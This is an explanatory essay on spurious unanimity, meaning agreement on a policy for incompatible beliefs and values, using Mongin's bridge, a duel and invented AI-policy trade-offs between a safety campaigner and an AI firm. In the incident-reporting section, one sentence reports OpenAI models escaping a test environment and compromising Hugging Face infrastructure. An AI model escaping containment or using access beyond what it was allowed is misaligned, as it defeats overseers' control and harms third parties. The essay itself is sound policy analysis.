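# When apparent consensus on AI safety policy rests on incompatible beliefs

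## When do people agree on a policy for incompatible reasons?

Spurious unanimity is a shared preference that exists only because people's differences in belief offset their differences in values. Everyone wants the same policy, but they expect different results from it and disagree about which results would be good. The term comes from Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher at the French research organisation CNRS. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which he had written eighteen years earlier, explains it with the story of a bridge.

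A poor country with old crafts and gentle farming lies across a river from a rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will build a bridge between them as soon as the people of the poor country agree. One group there expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end the old way of life, which it considers backward. Everyone else treasures that way of life and expects it to survive, because they think the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. They expect only a little traffic, which would make life slightly more convenient. The whole country therefore wants the bridge, but each group would lose its reason for wanting it if it accepted the other's forecast.

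The same thing can happen in AI policy. People disagree about how dangerous AI will become and about what they want to happen to the companies that build it. Together, these disagreements can put them on the same side of a bill.

### Beliefs, values and expected gains

We can state this idea exactly using terms from decision theory. A state is a way the world may turn out that the decision-maker does not control, and an outcome is the result of a particular choice in a particular state. A person's subjective probability for a state, or belief, is their confidence in it, from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that person's values, which need not be selfish. To evaluate a choice, we multiply the utility of its outcome in each possible state by the probability of that state, then add up the results to get the choice's expected utility.

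The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks them in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how the outcomes are ranked.

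A policy's expected gain applies the same sum to differences from the status quo. If there are two states, D and N, then

expected gain = P(D) × (gain in D) + P(N) × (gain in N),

and a person supports the policy when the total is above zero. A gain in a bad state means only that things go less badly than they would have gone without the policy. The numbers also belong to one person at a time. Doubling all of someone's utilities changes nothing about what that person prefers, and nothing in the theory makes 10 on Alice's scale equal to 10 on Bob's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Whether an expected gain is positive survives any such change of scale. A comparison of its size with somebody else's does not.

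Economists often use the Pareto principle to move from individual preferences to a group's. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. (In a stronger version, one person's preference is enough if everyone else is indifferent.) *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) compares two ways to apply the principle when outcomes are uncertain. Applied ex ante, before anyone knows which state is the real one, it concerns people's preferences among uncertain prospects, which already reflect their beliefs about those states. Applied ex post, it concerns their preferences among the outcomes in each state, so those beliefs play no role.

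Two people can agree to a bet because their beliefs are incompatible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, imagine Ann and Bill, who have a dollar each. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if oil costs more than $100 and Bill will take both if it doesn't. Each sees a 2/3 chance of ending up with two dollars, and so expects to gain about 33 cents on average. Both therefore support the bet beforehand, even though one of them will lose a dollar whatever the price of oil.

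### How two disagreements cancel

Mongin's algebra for the general case is short. Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Option a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it does not, while option b does the reverse. For any one person, the expected utility of a minus that of b comes to

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

The left-hand bracket depends only on beliefs and the right-hand one only on values. Suppose one person gives E a probability of 0.8 and values c at 10 and c′ at 0. The brackets are 0.6 and 10, so a's expected value is 6 higher than b's. Another person gives E a probability of only 0.2, and values c at 0 and c′ at 10. The brackets are −0.6 and −10, and a's expected value is again 6 higher, because the product of two negatives is positive. If these two people had disagreed only about the probabilities, or only about the values, one of them would have preferred b. Mongin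 and Pivato call such people "twice opposed".

Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, if two people hold different probabilities and rank one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for incompatible reasons. Such agreement therefore doesn't require an unlikely coincidence, and both people may reason flawlessly from what they believe and want.

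*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example from politics. A group must choose a voting rule for a proposed amendment. Some members want it to pass and believe that more than two-thirds of voters support it, while the rest want it to fail and believe that more than two-thirds oppose it. Everyone accepts a proposal to require a two-thirds majority, because they all expect that rule to produce the result they want. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, describes two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

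### Two things that look similar

People often support a policy for different but compatible reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a common form of this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning agreement on a practice without agreement on the deeper reasons for it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people feel an obligation to nature as such, some care about ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They could all be right, since a species can matter in itself, steady an ecosystem and contain a useful drug. The person who hopes for the drug need not think the others are mistaken about the world.

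Some alliances that outsiders find suspicious also don't depend on contradictory forecasts. The economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" holds that regulation lasts best when one group backs it on moral grounds and another for money. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, and bootleggers liked a day without legal competition. Both groups can agree entirely that the ban will close the legal shops on Sundays. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, an article for the magazine Reason, Yandle applies the theory to AI companies that ask for licensing.

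Even when people's forecasts really differ, their agreement may not depend on the difference. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 0.3. He supplies the $1 million in return for half the profit, which by his estimate gives him an expected gain of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8, or $800,000. The deal does not depend on their disagreement, because Barry would be even more willing to invest if he shared Agnes's estimate, and she would still want him to carry the risk if she shared his.

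Compromise and vote-trading can also look like agreement for incompatible reasons. Casella and Macé (2020) define a vote trade as one legislator voting with a colleague on one decision in return for the colleague's vote on another. The two still want opposite things on each decision taken alone, so their matching votes do not express a shared preference. Mongin similarly argues that voters can unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least, for strategic reasons, and that the Pareto principle does not apply to the result because their preferences never agreed. Casella and Macé (2021), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, also count bundling several issues into a single bill as an implicit trade. Here both legislators may prefer the whole bill to nothing even if they forecast its effects identically, because each accepts the part they dislike to get the part they want.

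Mongin also counts unanimity as spurious when people share the same beliefs but support a policy for conflicting reasons. In another version of his bridge story, everyone knows for certain that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but both groups accept the two together. Nakada and colleagues, like Gilboa and colleagues, connect the term with incompatible beliefs, and in that narrower sense the cynics and sentimentalists have only struck a bargain.

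### Three proposals for AI

Suppose that a government is considering three AI policies and consults a safety campaigner and an established AI company. AI either becomes dangerous within a decade (state D) or does not (state N). The campaigner gives D a probability of 0.7, and the company gives it 0.05. Which state is real depends on the technology, and a policy changes only how well things go in each state. The example is invented, though each policy resembles proposals in real politics.

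**Exclusive licences.** In this invented scheme, the government gives a few companies, including this firm, the sole right to build the most capable systems. In return, they accept inspections and a cap on prices. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems, but his request did not shut newcomers out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discusses a federal system that amounts to licensing, under a framework that officials had not yet made public in mid-October.

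The licensing scheme is worth +5 to the campaigner in D, because inspectors can restrain a handful of developers more easily than many developers racing each other. It is worth −6 to the campaigner in N, because there was no danger to guard against and a few companies now own a very useful technology. The firm gets +5 in N because the scheme shelters it from competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that incumbents gain pricing power or market share when regulation raises their rivals' costs. The firm gets −6 in D because it has sunk its capital into the licence, and a frightened government would take over the licence-holders first. The institute notes that some American lawmakers have already proposed letting the government seize the assets of companies thought to be building superintelligent AI. Without the scheme, the firm would have been one developer among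 many and could have sold its business early.

**Pre-release approval.** Any company may build a model, but a regulator must approve it before release. Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton wants a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before their sale. The campaigner rates this policy +7 in D, because the regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market no matter who made it. In N, useful products arrive late and cost more, but newcomers can still apply, so the campaigner rates it only −3. The firm rates it −4 in D, where the regulator blocks products on which the firm has spent heavily but the rest of its business survives. The firm rates it +6 in N, because approvals are routine, small rivals struggle with the paperwork, official approval wins over hospitals and banks, and prices are not capped.

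**Incident reporting.** This policy requires companies to report serious failures of their systems to a public body, which passes on the lessons. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in regulation. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the events to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

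In the reporting case, the campaigner gains in D because warnings come from inside every laboratory before any release, in time to act (+8). In N the reports still catch ordinary faults (+1). The firm also gains in both states. In D it learns from its rivals' accidents before it can repeat them, which may prevent a disaster of its own (+5). In N the paperwork costs little and the public record reassures customers (+2).

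Each party now weights these gains by its own beliefs.

| Proposal | Campaigner's gain (in D, in N) | Campaigner's expected gain | Firm's gain (in D, in N) | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licences | (+5, −6) | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.7 | (−6, +5) | −0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.45 |
| Pre-release approval | (+7, −3) | 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4 | (−4, +6) | −0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.5 |
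| Incident reporting | (+8, +1) | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 | (+5, +2) | 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15 |

All six expected gains are positive, so the campaigner and the firm both support all three proposals. A minister who saw only their letters of support couldn't tell whether the three agreements deserve equal weight.

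## Why might a unanimous preference not bind a decision-maker?

If only the campaigner and the firm matter, the Pareto principle settles the minister's problem. Both want all three proposals, so society should want them too. Mongin argues that a decision-maker may sometimes decline to follow the principle. He imagines an observer, who may be a policy-maker or just someone judging from outside, and asks what could give her a reason to prefer one option to another.

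### The argument from reasons

Mongin starts from three premises. First, the observer should have reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative. Second, the fact alone that people prefer it is not such a reason. Third, her reasons must come only from the individuals' preferences and their own reasons for holding them. The third premise expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle, which requires the observer to be "non-creative" and add no values or forecasts of her own.

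Since the preferences alone supply no reason, the decision-maker has only the individuals' reasons to go on. She can adopt those reasons if they agree. If they conflict, she needs a principle for choosing between them, and under the third premise she may not bring one. In that case, the shared preference gives her no reason to endorse it.

When a unanimous preference rests on incompatible beliefs, the unanimity gives a decision-maker no reason to oppose the preference either. Mongin says that the observer is not committed to the opposite preference, and that her deliberation has no determinate outcome. In his bridge story, the international organisation may not justify paying for the bridge by citing the country's unanimity. It could still study the likely traffic, form a view about whether the old way of life is worth keeping, and decide to build. The case for the bridge would then be the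 organisation's own, and one of the country's two groups would think that case mistaken.

The exclusive-licence case puts the minister in the same position. The scheme looks good to her only if she adopts the forecast and values of the same party, whether the campaigner or the firm. If she combines the campaigner's values with the firm's forecast, the expected gain is 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 6 = −5.45. With the firm's values and the campaigner's forecast, it is −0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = −2.7. The parties' agreement gives her no basis for choosing between their views. A real minister can commission her own forecasts, but any case for the scheme would then rest on those forecasts, and the agreement would add nothing to it.

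The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin defends it by considering what preferences might express. Someone who would rather read than do gymnastics has not shown that he ought to skip his exercise, or that libraries deserve more money, and Mongin does not see why a taste should gain authority because everyone shares it. Welfare matters more, and an option that makes everyone's life go better has a serious claim on the observer. But preferences are an unreliable guide to welfare, since a smoker can prefer to go on smoking when stopping would be better for him overall. Mongin thinks the Pareto principle gets much of its appeal from this similar principle about welfare, and some from the idea of democratic sovereignty. Anyone who believes that officials should defer to people's settled wishes, whatever lies behind them, will reject the premise, and the argument then fails.

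The argument also depends on what we count as a reason. The campaigner and the firm could each say they support licences because licences have the best expected results, and they would then agree on the reason. Mongin concedes that other ways of describing people's reasons might make the agreement genuine. He treats probabilities and utilities as the reasons because he assumes the standard theory of rational choice, in which nothing else can justify a choice.

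### A duel at dawn

A starker example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. One will win and the other will die. Each man gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing −5. If he thinks he will win with probability p, the duel is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5,

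which is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent. In the example each man is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Only one of them can, so their true chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but their estimates add up to at least 170. With similar beliefs they would both have stayed in bed.

Gilboa and colleagues are as restrained about the duel as Mongin is about the bridge. They do not argue that it should not take place, only that society should not use the men's unanimity to justify it. They compare it with an older example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which someone consults several experts about both the likelihood and the desirability of various outcomes. Every expert may prefer option a to option b even though b comes out ahead on the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities. Raiffa thought that the averages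 were the better guide. For the duel, the average utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins, so fighting is worse than not fighting at any probability. (This treats a unit of one man's utility as equal to a unit of the other's, which the theory of individual choice doesn't justify.)

The duellists can both be rational. At least one of them is badly wrong about his chances, but each makes the choice that follows from his beliefs and values. Mongin insists throughout on "ideally reflective individuals" who can state and defend their reasons, because attacking the Pareto principle by pointing to confused people would be too easy. The problem is how reasons differ across the group. The minister could therefore check the campaigner's calculations and the firm's, find no error in either, and still have an agreement that exists only because the two forecasts differ.

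### How much people must disagree

In Mongin's algebra, two people with opposed values both prefer option a to its mirror image b when one thinks event E more likely than not and the other thinks it less likely than not. In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms Mongin takes as his standard of rationality, any difference in their probabilities, however small, is enough to produce this kind of agreement. The axioms imply that a person can divide an event into smaller events in whatever proportion is needed, as if a fair die were always available.

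Suppose that person 1 gives some event F a probability of 0.3 and person 2 gives it 0.2. Both think F unlikely, so F itself won't serve as E. But they can agree about the roll of a die that has nothing to do with F. Let E be the event that either F happens or the die shows a one or a two. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3, about 0.53, and person 2 gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3, about 0.47. They are now on opposite sides of one half, as the construction requires. (If both had thought F likely, we would have used "F happens and the die shows a low number" instead, with a suitable cut-off.)

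The result is less alarming for practical politics than it may sound. Savage's theory covers preferences over every way of attaching outcomes to states, including the odd option with the die, whereas a parliament votes on a handful of bills. The construction also compares a with the same option with its outcomes swapped, so all that matters is which event each person thinks likelier and which outcome each prefers. The alternative to a duel or a licensing scheme is usually to leave things as they are, and then the size of the stakes matters too, so two gentlemen who each put their chances at 53 percent would not fight. Mongin proves that the theory cannot rule out such agreements, but how often real policies produce them is an empirical question.

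He also suspected that the problem would arise in other theories of choice, but did not pursue this. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians who are considering a reform and have no single probability in mind for state A. Both regard any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 as plausible. Each will call one policy at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every plausible probability. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 in state A and −70 in state B to one politician, and −70 in state A and 30 in state B to the other.

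Each politician's expected gain from the reform therefore ranges from −50 to +10, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. If society has to honour this shared refusal, it cannot say so either, although the average of the two politicians' gains is −20 at every probability. One politician refuses because the probability of state A might be 0.8, and the other because it might be only 0.2. They accept the same range of probabilities but rely on incompatible parts of it. Their shared refusal to judge is weaker than a shared preference for the reform.

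### When everyone knows the consequences

Mongin wanted his objection to apply even without uncertainty, an extension he called "delicate, and probably novel" in a text he presented at a conference in 1997. In his example, everybody knows what effects a bridge will have. The cynics support it because it will end the old way of life, and the sentimentalists support it because it will make the poor more comfortable. The cynics would rather the poor didn't become more comfortable, because they think the poor will then demand more of a say in politics.

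Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cynics value the end of the old way of life at +5 and the comfort at −2, while the sentimentalists value them at −2 and +5. Each group then values the bridge at +3 overall. Mongin still thinks that the observer should not endorse the bridge just because both groups favor it. She would have to decide for herself whether the two consequences are good on balance, and the Pareto principle provides no way to do that.

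This agreement seems reasonable, though. Both groups know what the bridge will do, and neither will regret agreeing to it. Each knowingly accepts a drawback to get something it wants. Coalition governments pass budgets the same way, with one party accepting the other's roads to get its own schools. If opposed reasons were enough to deprive an agreement of authority, most political compromises would have none. The observer can see that both groups are content with the exchange without sharing either group's values.

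We may well dislike the cynics' wish to keep the poor out of politics, but then we are objecting to what they want. The objection would be just as strong if everyone in the country were a cynic, and the unanimity would then be genuine by Mongin's definition.

The example also involves more uncertainty than it seems to. The cynics object to comfort because of a forecast about how the poor will behave, and the sentimentalists might reject that forecast. Mongin discusses a general version of this point. Economists of what he calls the ex post school keep the Pareto principle for outcomes but give it up for uncertain prospects. Their critics, including the philosopher John Broome, reply that no outcome is final, because each has further uncertain consequences. Mongin finds this criticism powerful. It suggests that bargains over known consequences are rarer than they appear, though it does not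 show that such bargains are defective.

Reasons may also matter more for some decisions than for others. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. He owes them only if he had a duty to take care, behaved negligently and thereby caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three vote against damages. But two of the three accept each point, so a panel that decided every point by majority vote would have to award damages.

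Nehring argues that the Pareto principle is compelling when people's own interests are at stake, but weak when they share responsibility for getting a decision right. On this view, the cynics and sentimentalists are entitled to their bargain because they are residents who will live with the bridge. A panel of officials who had to justify the bridge to others could not simply point to their own unanimous vote. The judges are an imperfect parallel because they disagree about the facts as well as the law, and they cannot all be right about the facts.

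### Why beliefs might be different from tastes

Many economists accept Mongin's objection only when beliefs differ. His unflattering explanation is that they usually take people's preferences as given and are willing to examine what produces them only under uncertainty.

Gilboa and colleagues offer a better defence in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, where they compare the oil bet with a trade in fruit. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. One apple is worth two bananas to Alice, and one banana is worth two apples to Bob. They swap, so that Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas. Mathematically, this is the same as the bet between Ann and Bill, with "a dollar if oil costs more than $100" in place of an apple and "a dollar if it doesn't" in place of a banana. The weights of 2/3 and 1/3 represent probabilities in the bet and tastes in the trade.

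An onlooker has no reason to talk Alice out of liking apples. But if one of Ann and Bill puts the probability of expensive oil at 2/3 and the other puts it at 1/3, they cannot both be right. The contrast is sharper when the differences are extreme. If Alice cares nothing for bananas and Bob cares nothing for apples, they have even more reason to swap. But if Ann is certain that oil will cost more than $100 and Bill is certain that it won't, one of them will be proved wrong within a year.

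Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, give the example of a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds it beautiful, the sale is unobjectionable. If he buys it because he believes it will let him foresee the future, and she sells it only because she is sure it won't, the sale looks rather like a hoax. They add that people argue over beliefs, such as whether a food is healthy, but not over tastes, such as whether to like carrots better than broccoli. Utilities also still matter once the uncertainty is resolved, because we still want people's lives to go well, whereas the old probabilities are by then out of date. However, an apparent taste can rest on a belief. If Alice prefers apples because she thinks they are healthier, her preference is open to correction.

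The asymmetry is clearest for preferences about fruit. It is less clear for the campaigner's dislike of a few companies owning a very useful technology, which is a view about what a good society is like. People argue about such views and sometimes change their minds. If values of this kind can be mistaken, then perhaps the cynics and the sentimentalists can't both be right about the old way of life, and Mongin's wider objection becomes somewhat stronger again. Even so, no later event will settle that dispute the way next year's oil price will settle the bet.

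Some theorists deny any asymmetry between probabilities and utilities. On one reading of Savage, both are only part of a mathematical description of what a person would choose, and it is a mistake to ask whether either is correct. The oil bet would then be no more suspect than the fruit. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but think it fits badly with how people use probabilities. They cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's observation that we can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our tastes should be.

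A more practical difficulty is that choices alone may not reveal which part of a preference is belief and which is value. Suppose the firm gives state D a probability of 0.5, but money is worth only half as much to it in D as in N. Its choices between sums of money will be the same as those of a firm that gives D a probability of 1/3 and values money equally in both states, because for both firms a dollar in D counts for half as much as a dollar in N. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject attempts to weaken the Pareto principle by treating beliefs and values separately, partly for this reason. Sprumont keeps the principle at full strength, but society's choices then no longer maximise expected utility. Such a trade-off is hard to avoid, because Mongin proved in 1995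 that when beliefs differ, a society that maximises expected utility generally cannot honour every unanimous preference unless one person dictates, as Baccelli and Pivato (2020) recount in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*.

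## Can a group rule honour every unanimous preference?

A group can honour every unanimous preference if its members agree on all the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what form such a group's rule must take. Later theorists found that the rule fails when people's beliefs differ, and they have been trying to fix it ever since. Each fix has a drawback, which the minister would also have to accept.

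### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. He assumed that every individual maximises expected utility, that the observer does so too, and that she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the individuals are. It follows that her utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. Mongin (1994) writes this as

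u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

If she must also follow their unanimous strict preferences, none of the weights needs to be negative.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two people, where each lottery can be described by two numbers, its expected utility for the first person and for the second. If two lotteries have the same pair of numbers, both people are indifferent between them, so the observer must be indifferent too. Her evaluation therefore depends only on the pair. If a fair coin decides which of two lotteries to play, the value of this arrangement must be halfway between the values of the two lotteries, both for each person and for the observer. With a biased coin, it is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. The observer's evaluation can meet these conditions only if it is a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

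Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount that the economist Amartya Sen thought it hardly relevant to social ethics. One reason for doubt is that the theorem's utilities describe how people choose among lotteries, so adding them up does not necessarily give total well-being. This dispute does not affect the mathematics.

When everyone shares the same probabilities, a rule of this kind never overrules a unanimous preference. Suppose the campaigner and the firm both gave dangerous AI (state D) a probability of 0.4. Pre-release approval would then be worth 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1 to the campaigner and −0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 2 to the firm. An observer who adds their utilities and uses the same probability gets 3, and this total is always positive when everyone's expected gain is positive.

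### What goes wrong when beliefs differ

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked whether a group could combine its members' beliefs into one belief and their values into one set of values, and then maximise expected utility as a person would. They required the group to adopt any belief all its members share and to make Pareto optimal decisions. The only way to meet both requirements is to adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

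Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, assumed only that the observer obeys Savage's axioms, as the individuals do, and respects the Pareto principle. He did not need to assume that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Under the weak version of the principle, which applies when everyone strictly prefers the same option, the observer's probabilities or utilities must be those of one individual, which is a form of dictatorship. Under the strong version, where one person's preference is enough if everyone else is indifferent, no rule works.

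Both results assume that everyone agrees on at least one comparison, and that people's beliefs and values differ enough that nobody's can be built by averaging other people's. Two people's beliefs meet the second condition as long as they are not identical. Brandl (2020) notes in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* that the problem disappears if everyone has the same beliefs or the same utilities.

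Two side bets show why the strong version is impossible to satisfy. The first affects only the campaigner, who gains 1 in D and loses 1 in the safe state, N. The campaigner expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the firm is indifferent, so the observer has to favour the bet, which she can do only if she gives D a probability above one half. The second affects only the firm, which gains 1 in N and loses 1 in D. The firm expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the campaigner is indifferent, so the observer has to favour this bet too, but that requires her to give D a probability below one half.

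The weak version doesn't cover these bets, because one party is indifferent to each. It does cover the exclusive-licence case, where the campaigner expects to gain 1.7 and the firm 4.45. For an observer who gives their utilities equal weight, the total is 5 − 6 = −1 if AI is dangerous and −6 + 5 = −1 if it is not, so she would reject what both parties want whatever probability she gave to danger.

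She could give one of them more weight. If the campaigner's utility counts for 70 percent and the firm's for 30, licences are worth +1.7 in D and −2.7 in N, and she can accept them by giving D a probability above about 0.61. But if the firm's stakes were twice as large, at −12 in D and +10 in N, both parties would still want the scheme, while under the same weights it would lose 0.1 in D and 1.2 in N. She would then reject it whatever probability she gave D. For any positive weights, there is a scheme like this that both parties want and she would reject, and she can avoid this only by giving one party no weight.

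The observer could instead add up the parties' expected gains, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. The licences then score 1.7 + 4.45 = 6.15, and by construction this method never overrules a unanimous preference. But it is a strange way to value outcomes, because the weight she gives each party's interests depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be. In D the campaigner's utility is multiplied by 0.7 and the firm's by 0.05, so the campaigner counts fourteen times as much as the firm. In N the multipliers are 0.3 and 0.95, so the firm counts about three times as much as the campaigner. In the standard theory, the value of an outcome cannot depend on the state in this way.

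She would also be choosing a policy that she considers worse in every state. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* studies this conflict between unanimity and "statewise dominance", the principle that an option with better outcomes in every state is better. It proposes a compromise that applies each principle only where the other agrees. The resulting rule mixes the two ways of scoring a policy and satisfies neither principle in full. In the licence case one score is 6.15 and the other is −1, so a mixture approves the scheme if the first score gets more than about 14 percent of the weight. Unless people essentially share their probabilities, a rule can satisfy one principle in full only by discarding the other.

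According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility by keeping the observer rational and dropping the Pareto principle. He pointed out that this response needs a separate argument for holding the observer to Savage's axioms, whereas his own objection to agreement for incompatible reasons does not. His objection also suggests a repair, which is to stop applying the Pareto principle to spurious agreements, because the proof only works if the principle is applied to at least one spurious agreement as well as at least one genuine one.

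### Pareto for agreed probabilities only

Gilboa and colleagues made such a repair in their article on the duel. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. A bet on a fair coin is a lottery, but the duel is not. Their restricted Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is indifferent between them.

On this restricted set of options Harsanyi's theorem still holds, so society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The condition also determines the form of society's beliefs. Suppose everyone gives an event a probability of exactly one half. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues build on this to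 prove that society's probability for any event is a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one. When none of the weights is negative, this is an ordinary weighted average, which statisticians call linear pooling.

Weighting the campaigner and the firm equally gives D a probability of (0.7 + 0.05)/2 = 0.375. This gives the following results for the three proposals.

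| Proposal | Joint gain in D | Joint gain in N | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licences | 5 − 6 = −1 | −6 + 5 = −1 | −1 |
| Pre-release approval | 7 − 4 = +3 | −3 + 6 = +3 | +3 |
| Incident reporting | 8 + 5 = +13 | 1 + 2 = +3 | 0.375 × 13 + 0.625 × 3 = +6.75 |

The minister would reject licences and accept the other two. The pooled probability affects only the size of the gain from incident reporting, and no value of it would change a verdict. The weights on utilities matter more, because with D still at 0.375, licences would pass if the firm's utility counted for more than about 2.1 times the campaigner's.

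The theorem does not fix the weights. A person's beliefs and utilities can be weighted differently, and some weights can be zero or negative unless further conditions are added. Even a dictatorship satisfies the restricted condition. Brandl fixes the weights by adding requirements, including that the rule treat everyone symmetrically and that nobody be able to impose a belief on society. The only rule left takes the plain average of people's beliefs and the plain sum of their utilities, after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. This makes the campaigner's units comparable with the firm's, but only by assuming that the distance from worst to best is equally important for everyone.

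The repair gives up much of the Pareto principle. All three of our proposals depend on state D, whose probability the parties dispute, so none is a lottery and the restricted condition does not apply directly to any of them. Even the agreement on incident reporting, which benefits both parties in both states, binds the minister only through the formula.

Pivato and Tchouante also object that there is no reason why one theorem should settle both what society should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh people's interests, which is a question of ethics. People can also agree on a probability by accident. For example, two people with different private information may each give an event a probability of three quarters, even though their combined information would rule it out.

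### Other ways to restrict the principle

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count an agreement only if it holds under every belief that society could consider reasonable. In the version that Kurata and Nakamura describe, each person evaluates the options with everybody else's probabilities as well as their own. Incident reporting passes this test because the campaigner and the firm each expect to gain even with the other's probability. The campaigner expects to gain 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.35 with the firm's probability of 0.05, and the firm expects to gain 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 with the campaigner's probability of 0.7.

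Pre-release approval fails the exchange, because the campaigner would expect to lose 2.5 with the firm's forecast and the firm would expect to lose 1 with the campaigner's. Licences fail by a wider margin. Billot and Qu prove that their condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, which is nearly the formula of Gilboa and colleagues. But their condition has the advantage of applying directly to a real bill such as incident reporting. What it gives up is any obligation to respect the agreement on approval, even though the formula, with equal weights, approves of that policy too. (No-Betting-Pareto is easier to pass, since it asks only for some single belief under which both parties would still want the policy.)

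Pivato and Tchouante separate the two questions they think Gilboa and colleagues treated as one. They use events on which even people with very different beliefs nearly agree. Two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if we measured it finely enough, both would put the probability that its tenth decimal digit is even at about one half. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why we can assign probabilities to a roulette wheel without understanding exactly how it spins.

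Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on such events, in the limit where people's probabilities coincide. This makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities but doesn't restrict society's beliefs. The result still holds when people get new information, because learning more about the weather barely changes the probabilities anyone assigns to the tenth decimal. A second condition, on beliefs, covers choices that involve only two outcomes, where everyone agrees which of the two is better. For people who maximise expected utility, it makes society's belief a weighted average of theirs. A decision-maker can adopt either condition without the other.

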